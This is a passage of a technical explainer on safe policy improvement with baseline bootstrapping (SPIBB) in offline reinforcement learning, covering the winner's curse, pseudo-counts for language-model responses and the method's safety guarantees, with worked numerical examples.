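# Falling back on a trusted baseline policy where training data is sparse

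## What does it mean to fall back on a baseline, and why would a learner need to?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without trying anything out. The record might hold a hospital's treatment histories or the transcripts of a shop's chat service. Learning from old records is attractive because experiments on patients and customers cost money and can do harm. But the people or programs that made the decisions favored some actions, so some appear in the record thousands of times, others once or twice, and others never. A learner looking for the best action can badly misjudge the rare ones.

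One remedy is to fall back on a policy that people already trust. The learner follows that policy where data is sparse and departs from it only where there is enough evidence for something better. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give practical reasons for this caution. Developers often deploy one system on many devices that they cannot patch quickly, and in crop management or clinical tests it may take years to learn that a change was bad. They argue that a trusted policy is usually available because most projects aim to improve an existing system, such as a dialogue system designed by experts.

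### The terms

A *state* is a situation in which a decision must be made, and an *action* is one of the choices available in that state. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. Each action yields a numerical *reward* and leads to a next state. The *return* is the weighted sum of these rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy is its average return.

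The *fixed dataset* is a list of past steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that generated it. The *baseline policy*, π_b, is the existing, trusted policy that the learner tries to improve on. The baseline is often the same as the behaviour policy, but a hospital may want to improve on its present guideline using records from doctors who followed an older one. The *count* N(s,a) is the number of times action a appears in state s in the dataset. *Coverage* is how well the dataset represents the actions that a given policy would take.

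The same framework applies to language models. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey with the same main title, treat the prompt as the state and the whole generated response as the action. They note that many methods also treat prompts as independent of one another. In that case there is no next state, so the discount factor drops out and the return is a single score for the response.

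That score comes from the *reward model*, which is trained on human or other judgements to rate a response to a prompt. Human judges mostly compare two responses, and researchers usually assume that the chance of preferring one to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of one point, for instance, corresponds to a 73% chance of preference. The *reference policy*, π_ref, corresponds to the baseline and is normally the model as it stood after the first step of the recipe. In the set-up of *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), the reference policy also generates the responses that people compare, so it is the behaviour policy as well.

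Counts are of little use here, because two long responses hardly ever match word for word and nearly every count is zero or one. Researchers look at probabilities instead. The *density ratio*, π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s), divides the new policy's probability of an action by the reference policy's. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses all the density ratios in a state into one number:

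D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|s) · log [ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the actions that the new policy takes. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy moves probability onto actions that the reference rarely takes. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, but Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that we can instead sample actions from the new policy and compare the log-probabilities that the two policies assign to each.

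### A constructed example with four actions

The following invented example uses numbers small enough to check by hand. It has one state and four actions, each of which either wins (reward 1) or loses (reward 0). The baseline generated the dataset of 100 draws, so it is also the behaviour policy. The learner has access to everything in the table except the true chances of winning.

| Action | Baseline's probability | True chance of winning | Wins in the dataset | Estimate |
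|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 54 of 90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.80 | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| D | 0 | 0.95 | no draws | none |

The baseline's expected win rate is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.614. A greedy learner, which always plays the action with the highest estimate, picks C and wins at a rate of only 0.20, even though it had the baseline available and its data gave a correct estimate of 0.80 for B.

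The density ratio and KL divergence measure how far it strayed from the baseline. Always playing C gives a ratio of 1/0.01 = 100 for that action and a divergence of log 100, about 4.6. Always playing B would give a ratio of about 11 and a divergence of 2.4, and always playing A would give 1.1 and 0.1. For D, both are infinite because the baseline gives it zero probability.

### Why the highest estimate is so often a lucky one

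Each estimated win rate is correct on average, but the estimates differ in spread. The typical error of a win rate p after n draws is √(p(1−p)/n), which comes to 0.05 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.40 for C. By taking the maximum, the learner tends to pick an estimate that is too high by chance, and these errors are largest where the counts are lowest. C had one chance in five of winning its only draw. If the table held ten actions like C, each drawn once, the probability that at least one would show a perfect record is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

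*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the long history of this effect through auctions, where it is called the winner's curse, and management decisions, where it is called post-decision surprise or the optimizer's curse. A small calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) isolates the role of selection. If a change does harm of size e and is measured with random error of the same typical size, the error averages zero over all measurements. But the measurements that show an improvement, which are the only ones anyone would act on, overstate the change's effect by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half e.

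Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, turn this into a general bound. Write f(x) for the true value of an option, g(x) for its estimate, x* for the truly best option and x̂ for the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ minₓ { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)] } + maxₓ { g(x) − f(x) }

The minimum is small as long as one good option has an estimate that is not much too low. The maximum is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. A single large overestimate can therefore ruin the choice, while underestimates are mostly harmless. In the four-action example, with D's missing estimate set to zero, the largest overestimate is C's, 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80, and the minimum is −0.05. Their sum, 0.75, is exactly what the learner loses by playing C instead of D.

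A large dataset does not help if almost all of it concerns one action. Buckman and colleagues describe a problem with 1,000 actions, in which the first wins 99% of the time and each of the others wins 1% of the time. The dataset holds 10,000 draws of the first action and one draw of each of the others. About ten of the bad actions will have won their only draw, while the good action will almost certainly have lost at least once, so the greedy learner nearly always picks a bad action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* for data that come almost entirely from an expert. For any dataset size of 500 or more, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 in which each draw has at least a 91% chance of being the best action, yet the greedy choice earns nearly 0.3 less than the best action on average.

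Buckman and colleagues argue that choosing a policy for many states is much like choosing one action from a very large set, so a choice among a thousand actions is less contrived than it may look. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are already about a trillion policies that fix one action per state. Having many states also lets errors spread from one state to another. An action's estimated value includes the estimated value of what the learner would do next, so one overestimate inflates the estimates for every step that leads up to it.

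### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

A model overfits when it reproduces accidents of its training data. The usual remedies are to test it on held-out data and to collect more data, but neither is enough here because the baseline rarely chooses C or D. Suppose someone tests the learner's estimates on another 100 draws from the baseline. About one of those draws will be C and none will be D. Estimates that are right about A and B but badly wrong about C will therefore be wrong on only about 1% of the test cases and look excellent, even though the greedy policy's choice depends entirely on the estimate for C.

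More data from the same source solves only part of the problem. After 10,000 draws, C will have come up about 100 times, its estimate will have settled near 0.2, and the greedy learner will not choose it. D will still have no draws, so no amount of data from the baseline can show what it would have done. Levine and colleagues put such counterfactual, or "what if", questions at the core of offline reinforcement learning, since a learner can only beat the recorded behaviour by doing something different. A learner that is free to act can correct an overestimate by trying the action, seeing the poor result and lowering the estimate, but an offline learner never gets that result. Levine and colleagues also reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which the true return first rose and then fell sharply as training went on. The fall looked like overfitting, but larger datasets did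 not generally prevent it.

Huang and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. They treat *overoptimization*, in which true quality falls while the estimated reward keeps rising, as a causal or counterfactual problem, because the human judgements do not cover every response the model could give. They point out that fresh feedback during training reduces it, which fits that explanation. A language model has few actions like D, with a probability of exactly zero. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small even when each word in it is possible, and for a dataset of any realistic size this has the same effect as a probability of zero.

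*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how easily the usual checks fail. It examines the common practice of fitting a model of outcomes to past data, using it to find a better policy, and then using the same kind of model to estimate how much better the policy is. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 relied on this practice. The researchers then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with outcomes set up so that no assignment could beat a random one. The method still reported employment gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% published for the real problem. The error persisted even when they combined accurate models, randomly assigned past decisions, a flexible enough model family, and separate data for learning and evaluation. This does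 not show that the real matching programmes fail, and one of the teams behind them has since established gains with a method that needs no outcome model.

That sounder method, inverse probability weighting, uses only outcomes that occurred and weights each one by its density ratio. Its estimates are still unreliable where data are sparse. In a new set of 100 draws from the example, there is a 37% chance that C never appears, in which case the estimate for always playing C is 0. If C appears once and wins, the estimate is 1. The method can't be used for D because there are no outcomes to weight.

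### Three ways to defer

If better checking cannot fix the greedy choice, the learner needs a different way to choose. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), from Laroche and colleagues, copies the baseline's probability for every action whose count is below a threshold and optimizes over the rest. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning ranks actions by a deliberately low estimate of their value, which is lower when there is less evidence, so C's single win no longer beats A's 54. The KL penalty, the usual choice for language models, reduces the reward by an amount proportional to the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

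These methods defer to the baseline in different ways. SPIBB needs to know the baseline's probabilities. A pessimistic learner may not use them, and it stays near the baseline only because the baseline's most frequent actions are also the ones with the most data. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference and doesn't account for how much data supports each action. A learner that never left the baseline would keep earning 0.614 even though B, at 0.80, is available. The methods can differ on whether nine draws of B are enough to justify a move.

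The same three questions apply to each method: what counts as poor coverage (a low count, a wide margin of error or a high density ratio), what the method guarantees and under which assumptions, and which of the baseline's flaws remain. The baseline in the example has three flaws: it plays A nine times in ten although B is better, it wastes one play in a hundred on C, and it never plays D.

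## How does SPIBB decide when to copy the baseline?

SPIBB decides by counting. The learner compares each count N(s,a) with a threshold, written N∧, that its designer picks in advance. A state-action pair whose count falls below the threshold is a *bootstrapped pair*, and on such a pair the new policy must give the action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it:

π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) whenever N(s,a) < N∧

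The learner may optimize everything else. ("Bootstrapping" here means leaning on the baseline. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning the word usually means building one value estimate out of another.)

Laroche and colleagues developed this rule as a shortcut. Ideally, a learner would consider every environment consistent with the data, keep only the policies that do about as well as the baseline in all of them, and choose the one with the highest estimated return. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes that search as intractable. Copying the baseline on rare pairs narrows the search to policies that differ from the baseline only where there is enough data to compare them.

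### The algorithm step by step

1. Count every state-action pair in the dataset and list the ones below N∧.
2. Build a model of the environment from the dataset, using the average reward of each pair and the frequency with which each next state followed it.
3. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, use the model to compute Q(s,a), the estimated return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards.
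4. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every bootstrapped action. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions and give the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest Q.
5. Return to step 3 with the new policy, and stop when the policy no longer changes.

Laroche and colleagues prove that this loop ends at the policy that performs best in the estimated model among those that obey the copying rule. A separate theorem bounds how far that policy's performance can fall below the baseline's in the real environment.

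A learner without access to the baseline's probabilities can estimate them from the dataset, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. This makes sense only if the baseline generated the data, and the estimate will be crude in a state with only three recorded visits.

In the four-action example there is no next state, so one pass through the steps is enough. The counts are 90 for A, 9 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, and the threshold determines the result:

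| Threshold N∧ | Bootstrapped actions | New policy | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C 100% | 0.200 |
| 5 (or any from 2 to 9) | C, D | B 99%, C 1% | 0.794 |
| 20 (or any from 10 to 90) | B, C, D | A 90%, B 9%, C 1% | 0.614 |

With N∧ = 5, the learner copies the baseline's probabilities for C (1%) and D (0%). It gives the remaining 99% to B, whose estimate of 0.78 is higher than A's 0.60, and the policy's value is 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.794. With N∧ = 20, the learner also copies the baseline's probability for B. That leaves only A to optimize, so A keeps its 90% and the learner reproduces the baseline. With N∧ = 1, a single draw of C is enough to let the learner change C's probability, and SPIBB makes the same mistake as the greedy learner.

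The threshold does not depend on how good or bad an action looks. After nine draws, the learner would be just as free to choose B with no wins as with seven, although with no wins it would have no reason to. Nine draws can also give a misleading estimate. If B's nine draws were repeated while A's record stayed at 54 wins in 90, there would be about a 9% chance that B won five or fewer and looked worse than A. With N∧ = 5, the learner would then play A 99% of the time and win at a rate of 0.596, slightly less than the baseline's 0.614.

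### The same rule without a model

Building an explicit model is impractical in large problems, so Laroche and colleagues also give a version that fits Q directly to the recorded steps. For a step that earned reward r and led to state s′, the learner moves its estimate towards the target

y = r + γ · Σ π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) [sum over bootstrapped a′] + γ · P(s′) · max Q(s′,a′) [maximum over the other a′]

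where P(s′) is the baseline's total probability for the actions in s′ that are not bootstrapped. The middle term values the actions on which the policy has to copy the baseline. The last term assumes that all the other probability goes to the best of the well-counted actions. If no pair is bootstrapped, the formula reduces to r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), the target of ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the version with a model and the version without one arrive at the same values.

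The target also limits how far a lucky estimate can spread. If an earlier step earns nothing and leads to the four-action state, with γ = 0.9, ordinary Q-learning gives that step a value of 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.90, because its target uses the highest estimate, which is C's. With N∧ = 5, SPIBB gives C's estimate only the baseline's weight of 1%, so the step's value is 0.9 × (0.01 × 1.00 + 0.99 × 0.78) = 0.70, close to the 0.71 that the new policy would actually earn.

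### Two looser versions

The copying rule stops the learner from betting on a rare action that looks good, but it also stops the learner from dropping a rare action that looks bad. Laroche and colleagues call the strict algorithm Πb-SPIBB and offer a variant, Π≤b-SPIBB, which may lower the probability of a bootstrapped action but never raise it:

π(a|s) ≤ π_b(a|s) whenever N(s,a) < N∧

To apply this rule, the learner goes through the actions from the highest estimate to the lowest. It gives each bootstrapped action its baseline probability until it reaches the first well-counted action, which gets all the remaining probability. Every action below that gets nothing. In the running example with N∧ = 5, the variant changes nothing because C's estimate is the highest. If C had lost its only draw, Π≤b-SPIBB would have dropped it and played B every time, for a win rate of 0.80 instead of 0.794.

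Nadjahi and colleagues replace the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows the learner to change any probability, but it charges for each change according to how uncertain the action is:

Σₐ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s,a) is an error estimate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s,a), and ε is the budget for each state. Solving this exactly requires a linear program in every state. A faster approximate version takes probability from the action with the lowest Q and moves it to the action that offers the largest gain in Q per unit of error, then repeats this until the budget runs out. Πb-SPIBB is the special case in which e is infinite for bootstrapped pairs and ε/2 for all others. Later researchers found an error in the safety proof that Nadjahi and colleagues published for Soft-SPIBB.

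An invented case with three actions shows how the methods differ. The baseline has made 50 draws, the threshold is 10 draws, and the error budget is 0.15. An action drawn N times has an error estimate of exactly 1/√N. Action Z was rarely drawn and has a low estimated value.

| Action | Count | Estimate | Baseline | Πb-SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
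| Y | 16 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Z | 9 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Πb-SPIBB keeps playing Z 18% of the time. Π≤b-SPIBB drops Z and puts all the probability on Y. Soft-SPIBB also starts by moving Z's 0.18 to Y, which uses 0.18 × (1/3 + 1/4) = 0.105 of its error budget. The remaining 0.045 lets it move another 0.10 from X to Y, at 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 per unit. Soft-SPIBB therefore drops a rare action that Πb-SPIBB must keep, but it moves less probability between the well-sampled actions X and Y than either of the other methods.

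If Z had won eight of its nine draws, both threshold methods would have left its probability at 0.18. Soft-SPIBB would have raised it to 0.46, because its budget allows it to raise a rare action's probability as well as lower it.

Dropping a rare action is less risky than switching to it entirely. In a single state, a learner that wrongly moves Z's share to Y loses at most 0.18 times the true difference between the two actions, while one that wrongly moves everything to Z risks its whole return. The safety theorem doesn't cover Π≤b-SPIBB, but in most of the tests by Laroche and colleagues it had higher returns than Πb-SPIBB and was safer.

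Part of that advantage came from the baseline. A reasonably good baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so an action it rarely takes is probably a bad one. When the researchers instead collected the data with a uniformly random policy, Πb-SPIBB did slightly better. They suggest that the strict version may be preferable when the new policy will collect the next dataset, since that dataset won't include any actions the policy has dropped.

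Nadjahi and colleagues contrast Soft-SPIBB with methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for fine-tuning language models. Both approaches keep a new policy close to an old one, but in Soft-SPIBB the permitted distance depends on how many samples support the change.

### What replaces counts when no state repeats

A helicopter's position and speed are continuous, so it will practically never be in exactly the same state twice. Every exact count is then zero or one, and any threshold above one makes SPIBB copy the baseline everywhere. The usual remedy is a *pseudo-count*, which is used like a count but also adds a fraction for each similar experience.

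Laroche and colleagues built SPIBB-DQN by training a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values, on the target given above. To find the bootstrapped pairs, they used a simple pseudo-count. For a state s and action a, it is the sum of max(0, 1 − d) over all recorded steps that took action a, where d is the straight-line distance between s and the recorded state.

The scale of the distance matters as much as the threshold. Nadjahi and colleagues, who used the same helicopter task, give the formula with 5d in place of d, so only states closer than 0.2 contribute. Suppose the dataset contains three steps that took the same action, from states at distances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The first formula gives a pseudo-count of 2.55 and the second gives 1.25. With N∧ = 2, the learner could optimize the pair under the first formula but would have to copy the baseline under the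 second.

In the helicopter task, each flight starts in one corner of a square with a random velocity, and the learner chooses among nine combinations of thrust while random noise disturbs the motion. A flight ends when the helicopter leaves the square, and the reward, between −1 and 10, is higher the closer it exits to the opposite corner. A flight also ends, with a reward of −1, if the helicopter goes too fast. To make the baseline, the researchers trained a DQN by letting it fly, stopped before it fully converged, and added randomness to its choices. They generated 20 datasets of each size and trained 15 times on each, for 300 runs per setting.

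With 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 recorded steps, an ordinary DQN did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average at every threshold N∧ from 1 upwards, but its worst 10% of runs beat the baseline only when N∧ was at least 8.

Nadjahi and colleagues repeated the comparison with Soft-SPIBB. With 10,000 steps, the scores were:

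| Method | Average over all runs | Average over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.30 | 1.59 |
| Ordinary DQN | 0.22 | −1.00 |
| SPIBB-DQN | 3.39 | 2.46 |
| Soft-SPIBB-DQN | 3.61 | 2.69 |

With only 1,000 steps, the two SPIBB methods averaged 2.74 and 2.72, still ahead of the baseline. These figures use the best threshold or budget for each method, which the researchers found by running the trained policies in the simulator. A hospital with only old records could not tune N∧ this way.

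The distance-based count is also slow to compute. It took about 20 minutes for 10,000 steps, and the time grows with the square of the dataset's size. Running the finished policy also requires the dataset, because the policy computes a pseudo-count in every new state to determine whether to copy the baseline.

### Counting text

Straight-line distance works for the helicopter because two helicopters with nearly the same position and velocity respond similarly to the same thrust. *Deep SPI* (2025) observes that standard safe policy improvement methods, including SPIBB, don't consider representation learning, meaning they take the description of a state as given. Most of the difficulty with text is finding a useful description.

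No threshold N∧ works when whole responses are counted exactly. At N∧ = 2 or more, nearly every response is bootstrapped and the new model copies the reference. At N∧ = 1, one favourable judgement lets the new model depart from the reference on a response, as one win did for C. Counting word by word hardly helps, because the state is then all the text so far. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes exact repeat visits to such states as exceedingly rare.

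A useful count has to group responses by meaning. A shop's chat service might tell customers "You can return shoes within 30 days" in thirty different wordings. If each wording were counted separately, thirty judgements of the same advice would yield thirty counts of one. Grouping responses by similar spelling would not work either, because "You can return worn shoes" and "You cannot return worn shoes" differ by only three letters but give opposite advice.

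Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the first of these problems *count fragmentation* in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*. They study Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching lines of reasoning and favours branches with few visits. In one example, the search had already followed a line of algebra eight times, but it treated a rewording of that algebra and a different approach as equally new because each had one visit. They prove that if every inferior strategy comes in m equivalent wordings, the search loses about m times as much reward in the long run as it would if equivalent wordings shared a count.

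Exact counting makes every response look new. An obvious fix is to sort responses into bins by meaning and count the responses in each bin. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CDE* using embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text. Most of the model's chains of reasoning fell into the same bin or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished them and nearly all of them looked familiar.

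Another approach trains a network to estimate the count. Each time a text appears, the program flips a set of coins, records them as a list of +1s and −1s, and trains the network to predict the list from the text's internal representation. Because the flips are random, the best prediction for a text that has appeared n times is the average of its n lists. The mean square of the numbers in that prediction is 1/n in expectation, which is 1 after one appearance and 1/4 after four. Inverting the mean square gives the pseudo-count. Because the same network handles every text, an appearance of one text also raises the pseudo-counts of texts with similar representations.

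Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used this estimate instead of exact counts in their tree search. With the trained models held fixed, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.79 percentage points for one model and 2.71 for another. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the coin-flip method to estimate counts for pairs of prompt and response, the kind of count SPIBB would need.

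A third measure works by geometry and needs no extra network. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average a model's hidden states (its internal activations) over a response to get a vector h, and compute

novelty(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over the vectors of earlier responses, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The result is large when h points in a direction that few earlier responses share. Take λ = 1 and nine earlier responses that all point along the first of two axes. A new response of length one along that axis scores 1/10, one along the other axis scores 1, and one halfway between scores 0.55. If every response had an axis to itself, the score would be exactly 1/(N + λ), so this measure extends ordinary counting to responses that partly overlap.

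The measure picks up useful differences. When Tuyls and colleagues rewarded novelty during training, their model solved as many problems from a 2024 mathematics competition with 80 attempts per problem as a conventionally trained version did with 256. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has since reused the measure for tasks whose answers a program cannot check.

All of these language-model methods use low counts to encourage exploration, whereas SPIBB uses them to decide when to be cautious, and mistakes there do more harm. An exploring model that mistakes a familiar response for a new one wastes an attempt, but if SPIBB mistakes a new response for a familiar one, it lets the learner rely on a score with almost no evidence behind it. The coin-flip method can make this error because training fixes the network's output only for texts in its training data. The formula doesn't guarantee that the output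 will be large, and the pseudo-count therefore small, for an unfamiliar text. Gains in exploration are thus weak evidence that a pseudo-count is safe to use as a threshold.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the geometric measure to make training more cautious. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response's representation points in a direction that is rare among the fine-tuned starting model's responses. This lowers the reward estimate, whereas SPIBB copies the baseline's probability. The method also measures coverage by what the starting model tends to write, which may not match the responses people have judged.

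SPIBB would be hard to apply to whole responses even with a perfect pseudo-count. In step 4, the learner adds up the baseline's probability over all the well-counted actions and assigns the total to the best one. This is simple arithmetic with four actions, but a prompt has too many possible responses to list the well-counted ones or search them for the best.

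## What does SPIBB guarantee, and how much data does the guarantee need?

SPIBB's guarantee limits how much worse than the baseline the new policy can be. Write ρ(π) for the value of a policy in the real environment, ρ̂(π) for its value in the model that the learner estimates from the dataset, and π_new for the policy that SPIBB returns. The *safe policy improvement criterion* is

P[ ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

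Here ζ (zeta) is the loss the designer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted probability that an unrepresentative dataset leads to a larger loss. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there must be at least a 95% probability that the new policy is no more than 0.1 worse than the baseline. Despite the name, the criterion doesn't require improvement. A learner that returns the baseline unchanged satisfies it even with ζ = 0, however bad the baseline is.

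### The theorem term by term

Laroche and colleagues prove that Πb-SPIBB, the strict version, meets this criterion with

ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] · √( (2/N∧) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − [ρ̂(π_new) − ρ̂(π_b)]

V_max is the largest absolute value a return can have, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the logarithm is natural. The first term is a margin for estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N∧, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the learner looks ahead, which is 20 when γ = 0.95. The logarithm appears because all the estimates have to be accurate at once. It contains 2^|S| because the learner has to estimate the probability that an action leads to each state. Since log(2^|S|) is about 0.69|S|, the data requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

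The bracket at the end is the estimated improvement over the baseline, which the learner can compute from its own model and which is subtracted from the margin. This improvement is never negative, because SPIBB returns the best policy in the estimated model among those that obey the copying rule, and the baseline is one of them. If the margin is 0.10 and the estimated improvement is 0.15, then ζ = −0.05, and the new policy is at least 0.05 better than the baseline with probability 1 − δ.

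### Why the theorem holds

With probability 1 − δ, the estimated rewards and next-state probabilities of all well-counted pairs are within about ε of the truth, where ε is the square root in the formula. These errors accumulate over steps, so the estimated value of a policy can be wrong by up to 2εV_max/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the estimate is too high by that amount for the new policy and too low by the same amount for the baseline, which gives the 4 in the theorem. The error limit applies to every policy that obeys the copying rule, so the guarantee survives the winner's curse that arises when the learner picks the policy with the highest estimate.

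Estimates for the rare pairs may be badly wrong, so the proof treats a well-counted action and any copied behaviour that follows it as one long action. Suppose that an earlier action led to the four-action state 100 times and that the baseline played C on one of those visits. The new policy will also play C 1% of the time, so the recorded outcomes of the earlier action already include C at about the right frequency.

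This argument works only if the baseline generated the data, since another policy would have played C at a different rate. The learner must also know the baseline's action probabilities, though *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) relaxes this assumption.

SPIBB's theorem extends one that Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow published in 2016. Under the older result, an unconstrained learner is safe if every state-action pair has a count of at least

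8V_max² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

The older bound requires a quarter as many samples per pair as SPIBB's theorem, but it requires them for all pairs, including those the baseline never tries. In the four-action example, no dataset collected by the baseline could satisfy it, because the baseline never chooses D. Laroche and colleagues report that the older bound was trivial in all their experiments. SPIBB doesn't need every pair to be well counted, because it copies the baseline on the pairs that aren't.

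### Thirty-three million samples per pair

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, rearrange the theorem to find the threshold that a given ζ requires. They leave out the credit for estimated improvement because nobody knows it before training:

N∧ = 32V_max² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

For a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, a guarantee with ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 requires an N∧ of about 33 million. This is the product of the fraction, 32/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 1.28 million, and the logarithm, 25.6. The learner could change the baseline's probability for an action only after seeing that action about 33 million times in the same state. Experiments with SPIBB typically use thresholds of about 5 to 20. Laroche and colleagues suspect that one factor of two in their proof is unnecessary, but removing it would only reduce N∧ fourfold, to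 about 8 million.

With N∧ = 20, the same formula gives a margin of 128. Returns between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so a margin of 128 doesn't rule out any outcome. The margin falls below 2 only when N∧ reaches about 82,000.

The bound is vacuous at N∧ = 5 even in the four-action example, which has one state and no later steps, so γ = 0. The margin is 4 × √(0.4 × 5.77) = 6.1 and the credit is 0.16, so ζ is about 5.9, although the most anyone can win or lose in this game is 1. If B's nine draws had misled the learner, its actual loss would have been 0.018.

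The theorem therefore can't certify a policy trained at a practical threshold. It does show that copying the baseline on rare pairs is enough, in principle, to make up for missing coverage, and how the possible loss depends on N∧, the planning horizon and the size of the problem. A designer who sets N∧ = 10 needs experimental evidence that this value is safe.

### The gridworld experiment

Laroche and colleagues tested safety on a 5×5 grid. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. A move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. With γ = 0.95, the baseline's value is 0.4 and the best possible value is 0.6. They ran the experiment 100,000 times, each time generating a dataset, training each method on it and evaluating the resulting policies. They measured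 safety by the average performance over the worst 1% of runs.

An ordinary learner, which optimizes in the estimated model without constraints, beat the baseline on average. But its worst 1% of runs did much worse than the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets, because those datasets still contained only one or two examples of some actions.

The worst runs of Π≤b-SPIBB stayed above the baseline. Πb-SPIBB fell slightly below it only when N∧ was low and the dataset held just 10 trajectories (complete runs through the grid). With N∧ = 20, both versions were safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

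Another method tested was to subtract a penalty from the rewards of rarely tried actions. With a penalty weight of 0.003, this did as well as SPIBB on average, but some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. At 0.002 or less, it behaved like the ordinary learner. At 0.004 or more, the policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data was plentiful, instead of going to the goal.

SPIBB performed far better in this experiment than its theorem guarantees. This is largely because the theorem applies to every environment with 25 states, including those where all the errors are in the most harmful direction, whereas the experiment tested one grid and one baseline.

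The same researchers then collected the data with a uniformly random policy, so that the theorem no longer applied. Both versions of SPIBB still clearly beat the other methods, but they were not completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the dataset had at most 20 trajectories. The ordinary learner was safe with 100 or more trajectories. A random policy tries every action often, so the learner has fewer estimates that are too high by chance to exploit.

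How much SPIBB helps also depends on how good the baseline is. The researchers tested baselines of different strengths on randomly generated problems with 50 states. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random play to optimal play, the ordinary learner improved on it safely, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way there, only the SPIBB methods counted as safe in the worst 1% of runs.

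### The error in Soft-SPIBB's proof

Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB, the version with an error budget, as more flexible than SPIBB but still safe. Their proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow much from one step to the next. More precisely, the average error estimate of the next state-action pair must be at most κ times that of the current pair, for some constant κ below 1/γ.

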